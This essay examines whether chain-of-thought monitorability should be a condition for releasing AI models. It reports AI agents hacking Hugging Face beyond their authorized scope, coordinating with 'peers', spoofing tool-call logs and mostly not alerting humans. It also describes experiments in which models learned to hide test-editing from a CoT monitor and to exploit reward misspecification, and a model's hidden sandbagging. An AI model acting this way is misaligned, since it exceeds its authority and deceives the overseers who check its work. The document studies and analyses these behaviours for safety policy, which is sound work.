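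- **9 July:** Agents organised large projects to make their cheating look legitimate. They had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got the flag.
- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board.
- **11 July:** Agents got their own code running on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds joined in.
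- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked them out.

The transcript check that the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted a flag it had worked out and received a perfect score. Anyone relying on the score would have counted this as a successful hack.

The agents' actions and messages were enough to show that they had attacked Hugging Face together, and their reasoning helped explain why. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers as one might guess. Roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many also wanted to help their "peers", sometimes at the expense of their own tasks.

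The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which had tried. These details matter to a developer trying to prevent a repeat, because better security would help whatever the agents were thinking, but only a change in training would address a tendency to join in because other agents are doing it.

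The logs also had serious limits, because agents had tampered with some of them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained "spoofed" tool calls, where the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the spoofing METR found was small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases.

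The agents didn't seem interested in altering their CoTs, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on the CoT may have contributed. If so, the investigation benefited from a choice that OpenAI could have made differently.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read themselves. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to have AI analysts do most of the reading. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators often found their judgement poor. In one transcript, an agent disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators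 could not rule out that some of the AI analysts were themselves being deceptive.

Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) said the incident showed that people cannot fully understand chains of thought. The investigators could not understand some passages, but the amount of text seems to have been a bigger problem.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions didn't include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty quoted passages of raw reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

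### Would a release criterion have helped?

The incident is strong evidence that readable reasoning is useful, but weaker evidence that it should be a condition of release. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended as a product, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

The attack also went on for days while the agents wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident. It has since begun checking its agents' CoTs much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The main problem in July was apparently that nobody was reading them closely enough, and a high monitorability score would not have fixed that.

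Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, goes further and blames the recent testing failures on faulty test environments. Thallam argues that the models did not outsmart the people testing them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. This is at least partly right about Hugging Face, since agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a system not designed to keep them apart. But it doesn't explain why so many agents carried on when they knew the attack was out of scope. Weak security and bad behaviour can both be causes, and investigators need evidence about the agents' reasoning to judge how much each contributed.

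### Reporting an incident without keeping the evidence

Readable reasoning is no use to an investigator if the developer has deleted it. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

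The Hugging Face case shows how easily evidence can disappear. On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, OpenAI replaced the shared system with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages on an earlier board that agents had used in late June. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to hide anything, and replacing a compromised system is a sensible security measure. But METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement. Automatic resets had also removed small parts of many later transcripts. After the incident, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model, so the investigators couldn't run experiments on it.

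The reporting duties also have gaps. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). NIST, the NSA and CISA also published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are voluntary.

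LaRoche's argument supports a rule about keeping records more directly than one about monitorability. A state could, for example, require developers to store their agents' transcripts for a year without setting a readability standard. But such a rule becomes less useful as the recorded reasoning becomes less informative. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether it tried to deceive people. Even with a complete archive, investigators may not be able to do this if the model did most of its reasoning without writing it down.

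### Can a chain of thought stand in for intent?

In the Lawfare article *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. They say AI "turned guilty" in the summer of 2026, and they call the Hugging Face attack a conspiracy. Both terms normally imply something about a person's state of mind.

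Their argument is easiest to test as a set of premises. This reconstruction also draws on O'Keefe's earlier work and on ordinary criminal law:

1. AI agents can do things that would be illegal if a person did them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, start from this premise and propose designing agents to obey the law.
2. Blame usually depends on intent as well as conduct. Criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Just Security explains.
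3. An agent's written reasoning is often the best evidence of what it was trying to do.
4. Without that evidence, it is much harder to distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from a mistake, or to tell whether the developer or the user was responsible.

It follows that a developer that releases an unmonitorable agent makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what the agent does.

The visa applications illustrate why intent matters. The 20 applications would look the same whether the model mistook the live website for another practice form or knew that the form was real and submitted it anyway. The first would be a careless error, but the second would be much more worrying.

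The comparison with human intent works fairly well as a point about evidence. Courts can't look inside a defendant's mind either, so they almost always infer intent from outward signs such as speech and writing, as *Mens ReAI?*, an essay on the legal status of AI, observes. A CoT could be unusually good evidence of this kind, because the agent writes it before it acts and often doesn't seem to expect anyone to read it. A prosecutor would highly value an email in which a human hacker admitted that the client had authorised only a different server.

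The CoT is weaker evidence than the email, though, because courts have long experience of how people's words relate to their intentions, while researchers are still working out how far to trust a CoT. The Hugging Face agents also received instructions from other agents, and may have thought those instructions were legitimate.

The comparison works less well for guilt. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, acknowledges that the law places duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons, so telling them to follow the law is currently a bit like telling cows to follow it. An agent's intent also does not automatically make its developer guilty, because corporate criminal liability in both the United States and England requires a human being with a guilty mind, as Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains.

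An agent's reasoning could still help establish what the people around it knew or should have known. A company with months of logs in which its agents planned break-ins would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. And if the CoT showed that a customer's instructions had led the agent to attack, some of the blame would shift to the customer. This may be the most practical version of the accountability argument, because it doesn't depend on whether an AI can have intentions in the human sense.

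Another objection is that the law could ignore intent. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes making whoever deploys an AI system strictly liable for the damage it causes, as the owners of farm animals often are. Victims would not have to prove what the system was thinking, so this kind of accountability could still work even if monitorability were lost completely.

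That is a good answer where the aim is to compensate victims, but only if someone can trace the harm to an agent. The author notes that strict liability generally applies in civil cases, not criminal ones. O'Keefe and Winter's argument is therefore strongest where fault matters, such as when deciding whether a company deserves punishment or whether a model is safe to keep using.

### Why developers might not preserve it on their own

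The case for a common standard rests on competition between developers. Delaney, Guest and Araujo warn in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models that don't reason in human language might perform about as well at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each could fear losing business to a rival that did not.

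Suppose two developers, A and B, would each make a profit of 10 if both kept their models' reasoning readable. If only one switches to less readable reasoning, it takes 4 in profit from the other. Each switch also costs both developers 2, because undetected incidents become more common and the public trusts the whole industry less.

| | B keeps readable reasoning | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 12 |
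| **A switches** | A gets 12, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

A does better by switching whether B keeps its reasoning readable (12 instead of 10) or switches too (6 instead of 4). B faces the same choice, so both switch and end up with 6 each, although both would have preferred 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A floor is a minimum standard that both developers must meet. If both expect it to hold, they each get back to 10. Each can still gain 2 by cheating, so the expected penalty must be more than 2 to deter them. With a penalty of 10 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 1, which is too low. With a 30% chance of detection, it is 3, which is enough. This is one reason for governments to invest in verification early, as Delaney and colleagues recommend.

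A floor is unnecessary if switching wins little business. If switching took only 1 from the rival, neither developer would switch, because each would lose more from weaker oversight than it gained. Suppose instead that less readable reasoning also saved each developer that used it 5 in computing costs. Both would then switch, each make 11, and prefer to have no floor. The government might still want one, because the table leaves out the harm to everyone else, but it could no longer argue that the rule was in the developers' interest.

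Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. If the tax is small, voluntary agreements may be enough to coordinate developers, but a large one would probably require laws or treaties.

A floor also works badly if it doesn't cover every developer. Suppose it binds A but not B, which is based abroad. B switches and makes 12, while A makes only 4. Without the floor, both would have made 6. The floor has some benefit, since A's models stay readable when they otherwise would not have. But customers move to B, so a growing share of AI use may involve the less readable models. A government could reduce this problem by applying the rule to any model sold in its market, though that wouldn't stop people from downloading open models.

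The example simplifies a lot. Unlike A and B, real developers compete over many releases and care about their reputations, and some of their leaders want to preserve monitorability for its own sake. OpenAI chose to disclose the decline in Astra's monitorability. But its chief scientist has also worried publicly about a race, so at least one leading developer takes the problem seriously. The argument for a mandatory floor depends heavily on the size of the tax, which nobody outside the companies knows.

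### How far the industry has gone

Developers have already endorsed some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, whose January 2026 brief recommends treating CoT monitorability as "a key safety feature" and a key metric in development and deployment decisions. A developer might, for example, reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum also recommends preferring designs that need a CoT for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals.

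This is an important concession that monitorability is relevant to whether a company should release a model, but it falls well short of supporting a government gate. The brief presents its recommendations as "industry norms" and does not propose a law or an outside judge. It sets no minimum score and no consequence for a low one. Developers would report their results "as appropriate" once standard tests exist.

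The Forum also treats several of its recommendations as considerations that others may outweigh. One example is process supervision, in which developers reward a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This might make a model safer but its CoT less trustworthy, and the Forum leaves open whether developers should use it anyway. That position is scientifically reasonable, and a strict release requirement could rule out the tradeoff.

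A bigger problem for the competition argument is that the brief qualifies its advice on training and design with "all else equal". In the example with two developers, all else isn't equal, because the developer that switches wins business from the other. The exception weakens the norm most when competition is strongest, which is when a common floor would be most useful.

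## Could a monitorability requirement defeat its own purpose?

A minimum standard for monitorability would give every developer a reason to raise its models' scores, but some ways of raising a score make a model harder to oversee. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues recount in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that when the government of Hanoi paid citizens for rat tails in 1902, people started farming rats. A developer that has to pass a test might likewise train its model to write reasoning that only looks clean. Critics can also object that a pass would reassure people too much, that the rule would cost too much, and that it would tie the industry to one way of building models.

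### Training a model to hide its plans

The worry about gaming goes back to an experiment that Baker and colleagues ran at OpenAI and published in March 2025. They gave a model programming tasks that required it to pass a set of tests. The model could edit the tests, although they had told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if the finished program passed the edited tests but failed the original ones, so they could identify cheating without reading the chain of thought (CoT).

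The researchers trained one copy of the model only to pass the tests. It soon learned to cheat, but it wrote its plans openly in its chain of thought, and halfway through training a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case. They trained a second copy to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. This copy solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the model discussed a few sensible ways to fix the program and then edited a test so that it passed automatically.

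The model was not a frontier model, and the cheating was simple enough to need little reasoning. The researchers also hid the model's actions from the monitor, and those actions would have revealed this kind of cheating. They thought more complex cheating might be much harder to hide, though they expected models to get better at hiding it.

The second copy cheated often and the monitor missed nearly all of it, so it would have failed a well-designed monitorability test with a score close to zero. A test that only counted how often the CoT mentioned cheating would have passed it. The best reply to the objection is that a criterion should score the monitor on misconduct that testers can confirm by other means, so that a model gains nothing by hiding it.

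Some proposed measures don't work that way. Davies and Bearman want developers to report several indicators, including a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the CoT. A developer could raise this score by training the model to write tidy prose. Davies and Bearman hope that reporting the indicators together would expose this, because a model with very readable reasoning and a poor detection rate would look odd. They also avoid prescribing particular tests, partly so that developers have no fixed target to train towards. That makes sense if developers only have to disclose their results, but if release depended on those results, a developer could choose the easiest test.

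Hidden test sets would help, because Guan and colleagues have made most of OpenAI's datasets public. The hidden tasks would also have to be varied. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers trained two models to be less monitorable. They rewarded one for writing CoTs that made its actions hard to predict. Its CoTs became very short, and some consisted of filler words such as "Weasel". The evaluation suite easily detected this change. They penalised the other for mentioning three topics, one of which was cheating on tasks, and its score fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations. The researchers suspect that the topics rarely came up in training, so the model may not have learned to hide much. Even so, a test set without that one evaluation would have missed the drop.

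### Inspecting how developers train

A government could also ban training against a monitor and check that developers comply. Even a developer that meant to comply could break the ban, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both graded CoTs by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the CoT to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, and a separate error affected a much smaller share of one model's training.

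Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random samples of the reward system's inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If an error affects a share *p* of episodes, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This supports Redwood's view, but it also means that a sample of that size would probably miss rare errors.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance of finding it in 100 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
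|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Anthropic, earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

An automatic check would work better for rare errors. The inspector changes the CoT in a training transcript, leaves the rest unchanged and sees whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that it would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to set up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks. That is little enough work for a government to require it.

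Inspection matters because a monitorability test may miss the damage. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood Research imagined a model that mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected runs and received a lower reward only in those runs. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals without changing its monitorability score. OpenAI staff considered this scenario unlikely. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed signs of this general kind.

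Developers can also damage the CoT without grading it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a test in which researchers penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and checked whether the model also used the word less in its CoT. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that training pressure on answers sometimes affects the CoT in this way.

Flawed rewards can have a similar effect. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to overshoot, sometimes threefold, while still reasoning in their CoTs about how to stay within the limit. Across three such tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in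 which a model had exploited the reward. Nobody had penalised these models for what they wrote in their CoTs. Mistakes in rewards are hard to avoid in complex tasks, so a developer could comply with a ban on such penalties and still produce a model like this.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy in which a language model inferred from training examples what the reward actually favoured and described it in the prompt. Models trained with this description wrote about the real reward much more openly, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the metric.

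Another team improved monitorability without telling the model what to disclose. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a CoT for being informative about the output that follows it. Suppose a model writes four CoTs for the same prompt. One of them leads to an output that has a probability of 0.8 after that CoT, but only 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, and the reward before adjusting for the output's length is

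ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.98

If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. Bland reasoning that would fit any output therefore earns nothing.

Researchers tested the extra training on a small model that had learned to cheat at programming and hide it. Before the training, the model cheated in 86% of runs and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, it cheated in 27% of runs and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer chains of thought instead raised the catch rate only to 3.9%.

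Most of the repaired model's remaining cheating still went undetected, and Anwar and colleagues don't know whether the gains would last through further training or hold up against determined attempts at evasion. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) also describes a theoretical gap, in that a CoT can become more informative about the output as a whole without revealing more about the particular misconduct a monitor is looking for.

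These results count against a blanket ban on training the CoT, because it would prohibit training that makes the CoT easier to monitor as well as training that makes it harder. A narrower ban on rewarding models for leaving things out, or for sounding good, would avoid this. Gaming is therefore a strong objection to rules that reward clean-looking reasoning, but a weaker one to rules that use confirmed misconduct, private tasks and inspection of training. Even under the latter, a developer could still train a model to be frank in situations that resemble a test, and nobody has a reliable way to rule that out.

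### A pass that reassures too much

Even an honest pass could mislead if the model's reasoning leaves out what matters. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a bias in the prompt could change a model's answer without the CoT mentioning it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in models trained to reason. Other evidence is more encouraging. In 2025, Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier model during its training, and a monitor that could read its CoT as well as its actions caught 95% of the instances of two common kinds of cheating.

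Newer measurements vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 models that answered questions containing hints. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged it in their CoTs in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method of grading the CoTs gave an average of 82.6%. A regulator with a 75% threshold would have failed the average model under the first method and passed it under the second.

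These tests may understate how well CoT monitoring works, since following a hint can take almost no reasoning. Some researchers expected models to reveal much more on problems they couldn't solve without a CoT. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* tests this on difficult medical diagnoses, using cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a CoT. In the study, researchers removed one fact about the patient and measured how much the model's accuracy fell, much as OpenAI's intervention tests do with hints.

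By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never mentioned that either had done so. The model needed its CoT to work through the whole case, but perhaps not to take account of the patient's sex.

Considering a patient's sex in a diagnosis isn't wrong, and the researchers used fairly small open models. They expect a chain of thought to reveal a factor if the model has to reason about it over many steps, though they haven't shown this. If they're right, a plan to break out of a secure system would be much easier to spot than a slight bias. But an agent that quietly favoured one supplier could do a lot of harm over thousands of decisions without ever needing to reason about that preference.

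Baker and colleagues think full faithfulness is probably impossible, because only the model's complete internal activity could represent its entire reasoning. They ask instead whether the CoT contains everything a monitor needs to predict one property of the output. A CoT might be faithful enough to reveal cheating but not bias. This narrower standard is more useful for a regulator, who should then state which kinds of misconduct a pass covers.

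A regulator would also need more than one test. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a CoT can be unfaithful, each of which calls for a different check:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then invent reasons for it. Testers can plant a hint and see whether the CoT admits its influence.
- The model may use the CoT as room to compute while the words describe something else. Testers can alter the CoT and see whether performance suffers as expected.
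- The model may encode information in its choice of words. Testers can paraphrase the CoT and see whether performance drops.

They found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

Developers already rely on CoT monitoring, so the danger of false assurance exists with or without a requirement. OpenAI tested whether its monitors could catch GPT-6 Astra's hidden sandbagging and found that they missed most of it. Requiring such tests would reveal more gaps like this. The requirement would do harm mainly if officials treated a pass as a reason to drop other safeguards, such as limits on what an agent can access.

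### What readable reasoning costs

A developer might pay the monitorability tax by releasing a slightly less capable model, or by spending more to run one.

OpenAI studied the tax in December 2025. It trained a family of models, with the largest using roughly 100 times as much pretraining computation as the smallest, and then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning. It ran each model at several reasoning settings and compared their monitorability at equal levels of skill in science, maths and programming. It found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computation. A developer could instead use that extra computation to let the larger model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable. OpenAI counts missing out on that gain as part of the tax.

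Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens for a task, while a smaller one costs $4 per million and needs 4,000. The task costs 1 cent with the large model and 1.6 cents with the smaller one, a tax of 60%. The customer may also wait longer for the smaller model's answer, and OpenAI did not take that delay into account.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model didn't fit the pattern. The tests also resembled the tasks the models had trained on. And the study came nine months before Astra, which can do far more without writing anything down, so the tax on current models may be quite different.

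More recently, Anwar and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter CoTs, which made it cheaper to run but less monitorable. They then used their method to recover some of the lost monitorability. On science questions, the model regained 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it regained only 24% and kept 73%. The original loss was small, at about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale, so we can infer little from these results about what it would take to repair a model that is very hard to monitor.

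A monitorability requirement that burdens American developers could help their foreign rivals. There is little direct evidence on this, but foreign models have not been consistently harder to monitor. In OpenAI's comparison of models from 2025, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model were about as monitorable as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, given the length of their chains of thought. The best and worst scores in *Lie to Me* both belonged to models from Chinese companies. These results don't show what foreign developers would do if an American rule gave them an advantage.

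A monitorability requirement is harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to reason less readably after it has passed. But outside monitors can read their full chain of thought, whereas Google and Anthropic offered only summaries for many of the closed models that OpenAI wanted to compare.

The cost objection is most persuasive against a single standard for every use. *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that developers currently choose how long a model reasons when they deploy it, so they could accept the cost for an agent that manages a bank's servers and avoid it for a chatbot that suggests recipes. Whether the cost would be acceptable even for the bank depends on figures that developers have but haven't published.

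### Freezing one design

A rule requiring a readable CoT would favour models that reason in text. If someone invented a design that reasoned in another form but was just as easy to oversee, the rule might keep it off the market. Developers and researchers might also neglect other kinds of monitoring because the rule would give no credit for them. OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that the field needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the CoT.

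The most obvious substitute is to monitor what the agent does. In Baker and colleagues' study, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60% of the two common kinds of cheating, while one that also saw the CoT caught 95%. The gap was much larger for one kind (40% against 93%) than for the other (80% against 97%). *Monitoring Monitorability* calls action-only monitors "middling" across OpenAI's wider evaluation suite.

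A model that is hard to monitor through its CoT isn't always hard to monitor through its actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest model in OpenAI's comparison to monitor through its CoT, but relatively easy to monitor through its actions. Astra's actions are also easier to monitor than its predecessor's in ordinary use. A reviewer who looked only at the CoT would underestimate how easy both models are to monitor.

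The other main substitute is to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. One simple tool is a probe, a small formula fitted to labelled examples to predict a behaviour from the activations. Anwar and colleagues stopped a small model partway through its CoT on harmful requests and tried to predict whether its final response would be safe. They compared a probe with a language model that read the request and the CoT so far. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing scores 50%.

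| Set of harmful requests | Monitor reading the CoT | Probe | Monitor, after monitorability training | Probe, after monitorability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 73.6% |

The probe did better every time, which is promising, but it was still often wrong, and the study covered only one small model and one kind of behaviour. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it is looking for, whereas someone reading a CoT may notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for. The probe wasn't fully independent of the CoT, since the researchers applied it after the model had written part of its reasoning. Training the model to write more informative CoTs improved both methods.

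A government can avoid much of the lock-in by requiring that a monitor catch a certain share of misconduct and letting the developer choose what evidence the monitor uses. OpenAI designed its suite so that testers can apply it to actions or activations as well as to CoTs. Davies and Bearman also propose that developers report how well monitors do with the CoT alone, with actions alone and with all the evidence. They think policymakers should reconsider how much priority to give the CoT if it stops adding much, either because it has become uninformative or because other methods have caught up.

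A developer that wanted to abandon readable reasoning would then have to show that its replacement worked just as well. Davies and Bearman report that Shah and Dragan have proposed such a requirement. The requirement would still favour existing designs, because current tests need thousands of episodes to rule out a small decline and a new design would start with no track record. For the most capable agents, that bias is reasonable for now. A developer can adopt a new design later if the substitutes improve, but may struggle to return to readable reasoning once its products and training methods depend on something else. The bias would become harder to defend if governments kept the rule without paying for work on the alternatives. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers start developing ways to monitor the next generation of designs now, in case efforts to preserve the current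 ones fail.

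## Do any existing rules already ask about monitorability?

The closest existing rule is the European Union's code for developers of advanced AI, which gives a less readable chain of thought (CoT) as an example of something to report to the regulator. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety policies but let them decide most of the contents. The British government tests monitorability by agreement with developers but can't stop a release. OpenAI's policy refers to models that can evade CoT monitoring. None of these requires a model to reach a monitorability score before release.

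### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with further duties for the most capable models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to meet those duties. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its safety and security chapter. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional and that companies can show compliance in other ways. According to the European Commission, developers can rely on the safety chapter to meet their duties for systemic-risk models, although following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

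For each of these models, a signatory has to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. Under Measure 7.5, the signatory must explain in the report whether the model materially changes the risks that developers have to manage. This can include information about how well safeguards work, for example if "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

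This is close to a duty to report reduced monitorability, but a developer could dispute it, because legibility is only part of monitorability. For example, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was mostly legible, but there was less of it and Astra could leave things out. OpenAI might therefore argue that the measure didn't apply. That argument would probably fail, because the measure gives legibility only as an example and covers any information that matters for judging safeguards. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

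It is harder to tell whether a developer must report a small decline. The Code doesn't define "material", name a test or set a threshold, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a decline is worth reporting, and one developer could report a decline that another would not.

Under Appendix 3.3, if a developer's case for releasing a model depends on a particular safeguard, the developer has to test how well that safeguard works, including against deliberate attempts to defeat it. A developer that counts CoT monitoring among its reasons for release therefore has to test the monitoring, which makes it harder to avoid reporting on monitorability by never measuring it. A developer that relies on other safeguards may not have to test CoT monitoring, even if its model's reasoning has become hard to read.

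Several other provisions bear on monitorability:

- Every signatory has to assess the risk of losing control of its model. The Code lists "capabilities to evade human oversight" and a lack of transparency among the possible sources of risk.
- Evaluators must get adequate access to the model, which can include its CoTs and activations. With some exceptions, they must include independent outsiders. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.
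- After release, the developer must usually give some independent evaluators free access to the model's CoTs, where these exist. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.
- The Model Report has to describe the limits of each safeguard. The Code's example is training on bad behaviour that makes later bad behaviour harder to identify, which is much like what happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

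The report also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Five is very few. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, the chance that five samples include at least one such run is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The AI Office would need 45 samples for a 90% chance. It can ask for more, and developers must also supply any transcript that materially affects how they understand a risk. But the Code doesn't specify whether the samples must include the raw chain of thought.

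Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory can release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict the model or hold it back. But each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. It has to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and it may add other measures, which could include monitorability. Poor monitorability therefore blocks a release only if the developer's own criteria make it disqualifying, or if the developer can't justify the release without good monitorability.

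### What the AI Office can find out about Astra

Astra is a useful test of the Code because OpenAI disclosed that the model's monitorability had declined. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI is a full signatory and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report monitorability. In Europe, that report goes to a named recipient by a set deadline.

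The deadline is the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days (until 24 September for a model released on 3 September). The developer must still send an interim report without delay. That report must include the reasons for releasing the model and the information that Measure 7.5 requires, so the developer can't put off reporting a less readable CoT.

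The AI Office could also find out who is right about Astra's design. The Model Report has to describe a model's architecture in general terms and explain how it differs from the developer's other models, and the AI Office can request a detailed description. Officials could learn whether Astra runs its layers more than once, and how many times, while outside researchers have to interpret Pachocki's "factor of two". The officials couldn't simply publish the answer, because the AI Act protects trade secrets.

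The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The main public record of Astra's monitorability is the system card. OpenAI revised it on 9 September to say more about the limits of its alignment tests, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The Code doesn't require OpenAI to publish what it told the AI Office about the decline.

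The AI Office has had real powers only since 2 August 2026, a month before Astra came out. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). It can also have a model recalled. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

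According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. The Office could therefore ask OpenAI for all its monitorability results and then run its own tests on Astra.

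Forcing OpenAI to change or withdraw the model would be much harder. A low monitorability score doesn't break any rule, so the AI Office would have to show that OpenAI had failed in a broader duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. Developers also still partly define what compliance means. Martino Lena argues that companies shape a model's safety when they decide what counts as "safe", which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. One such decision would be to stop after ten monitorability tests because the results looked acceptable.

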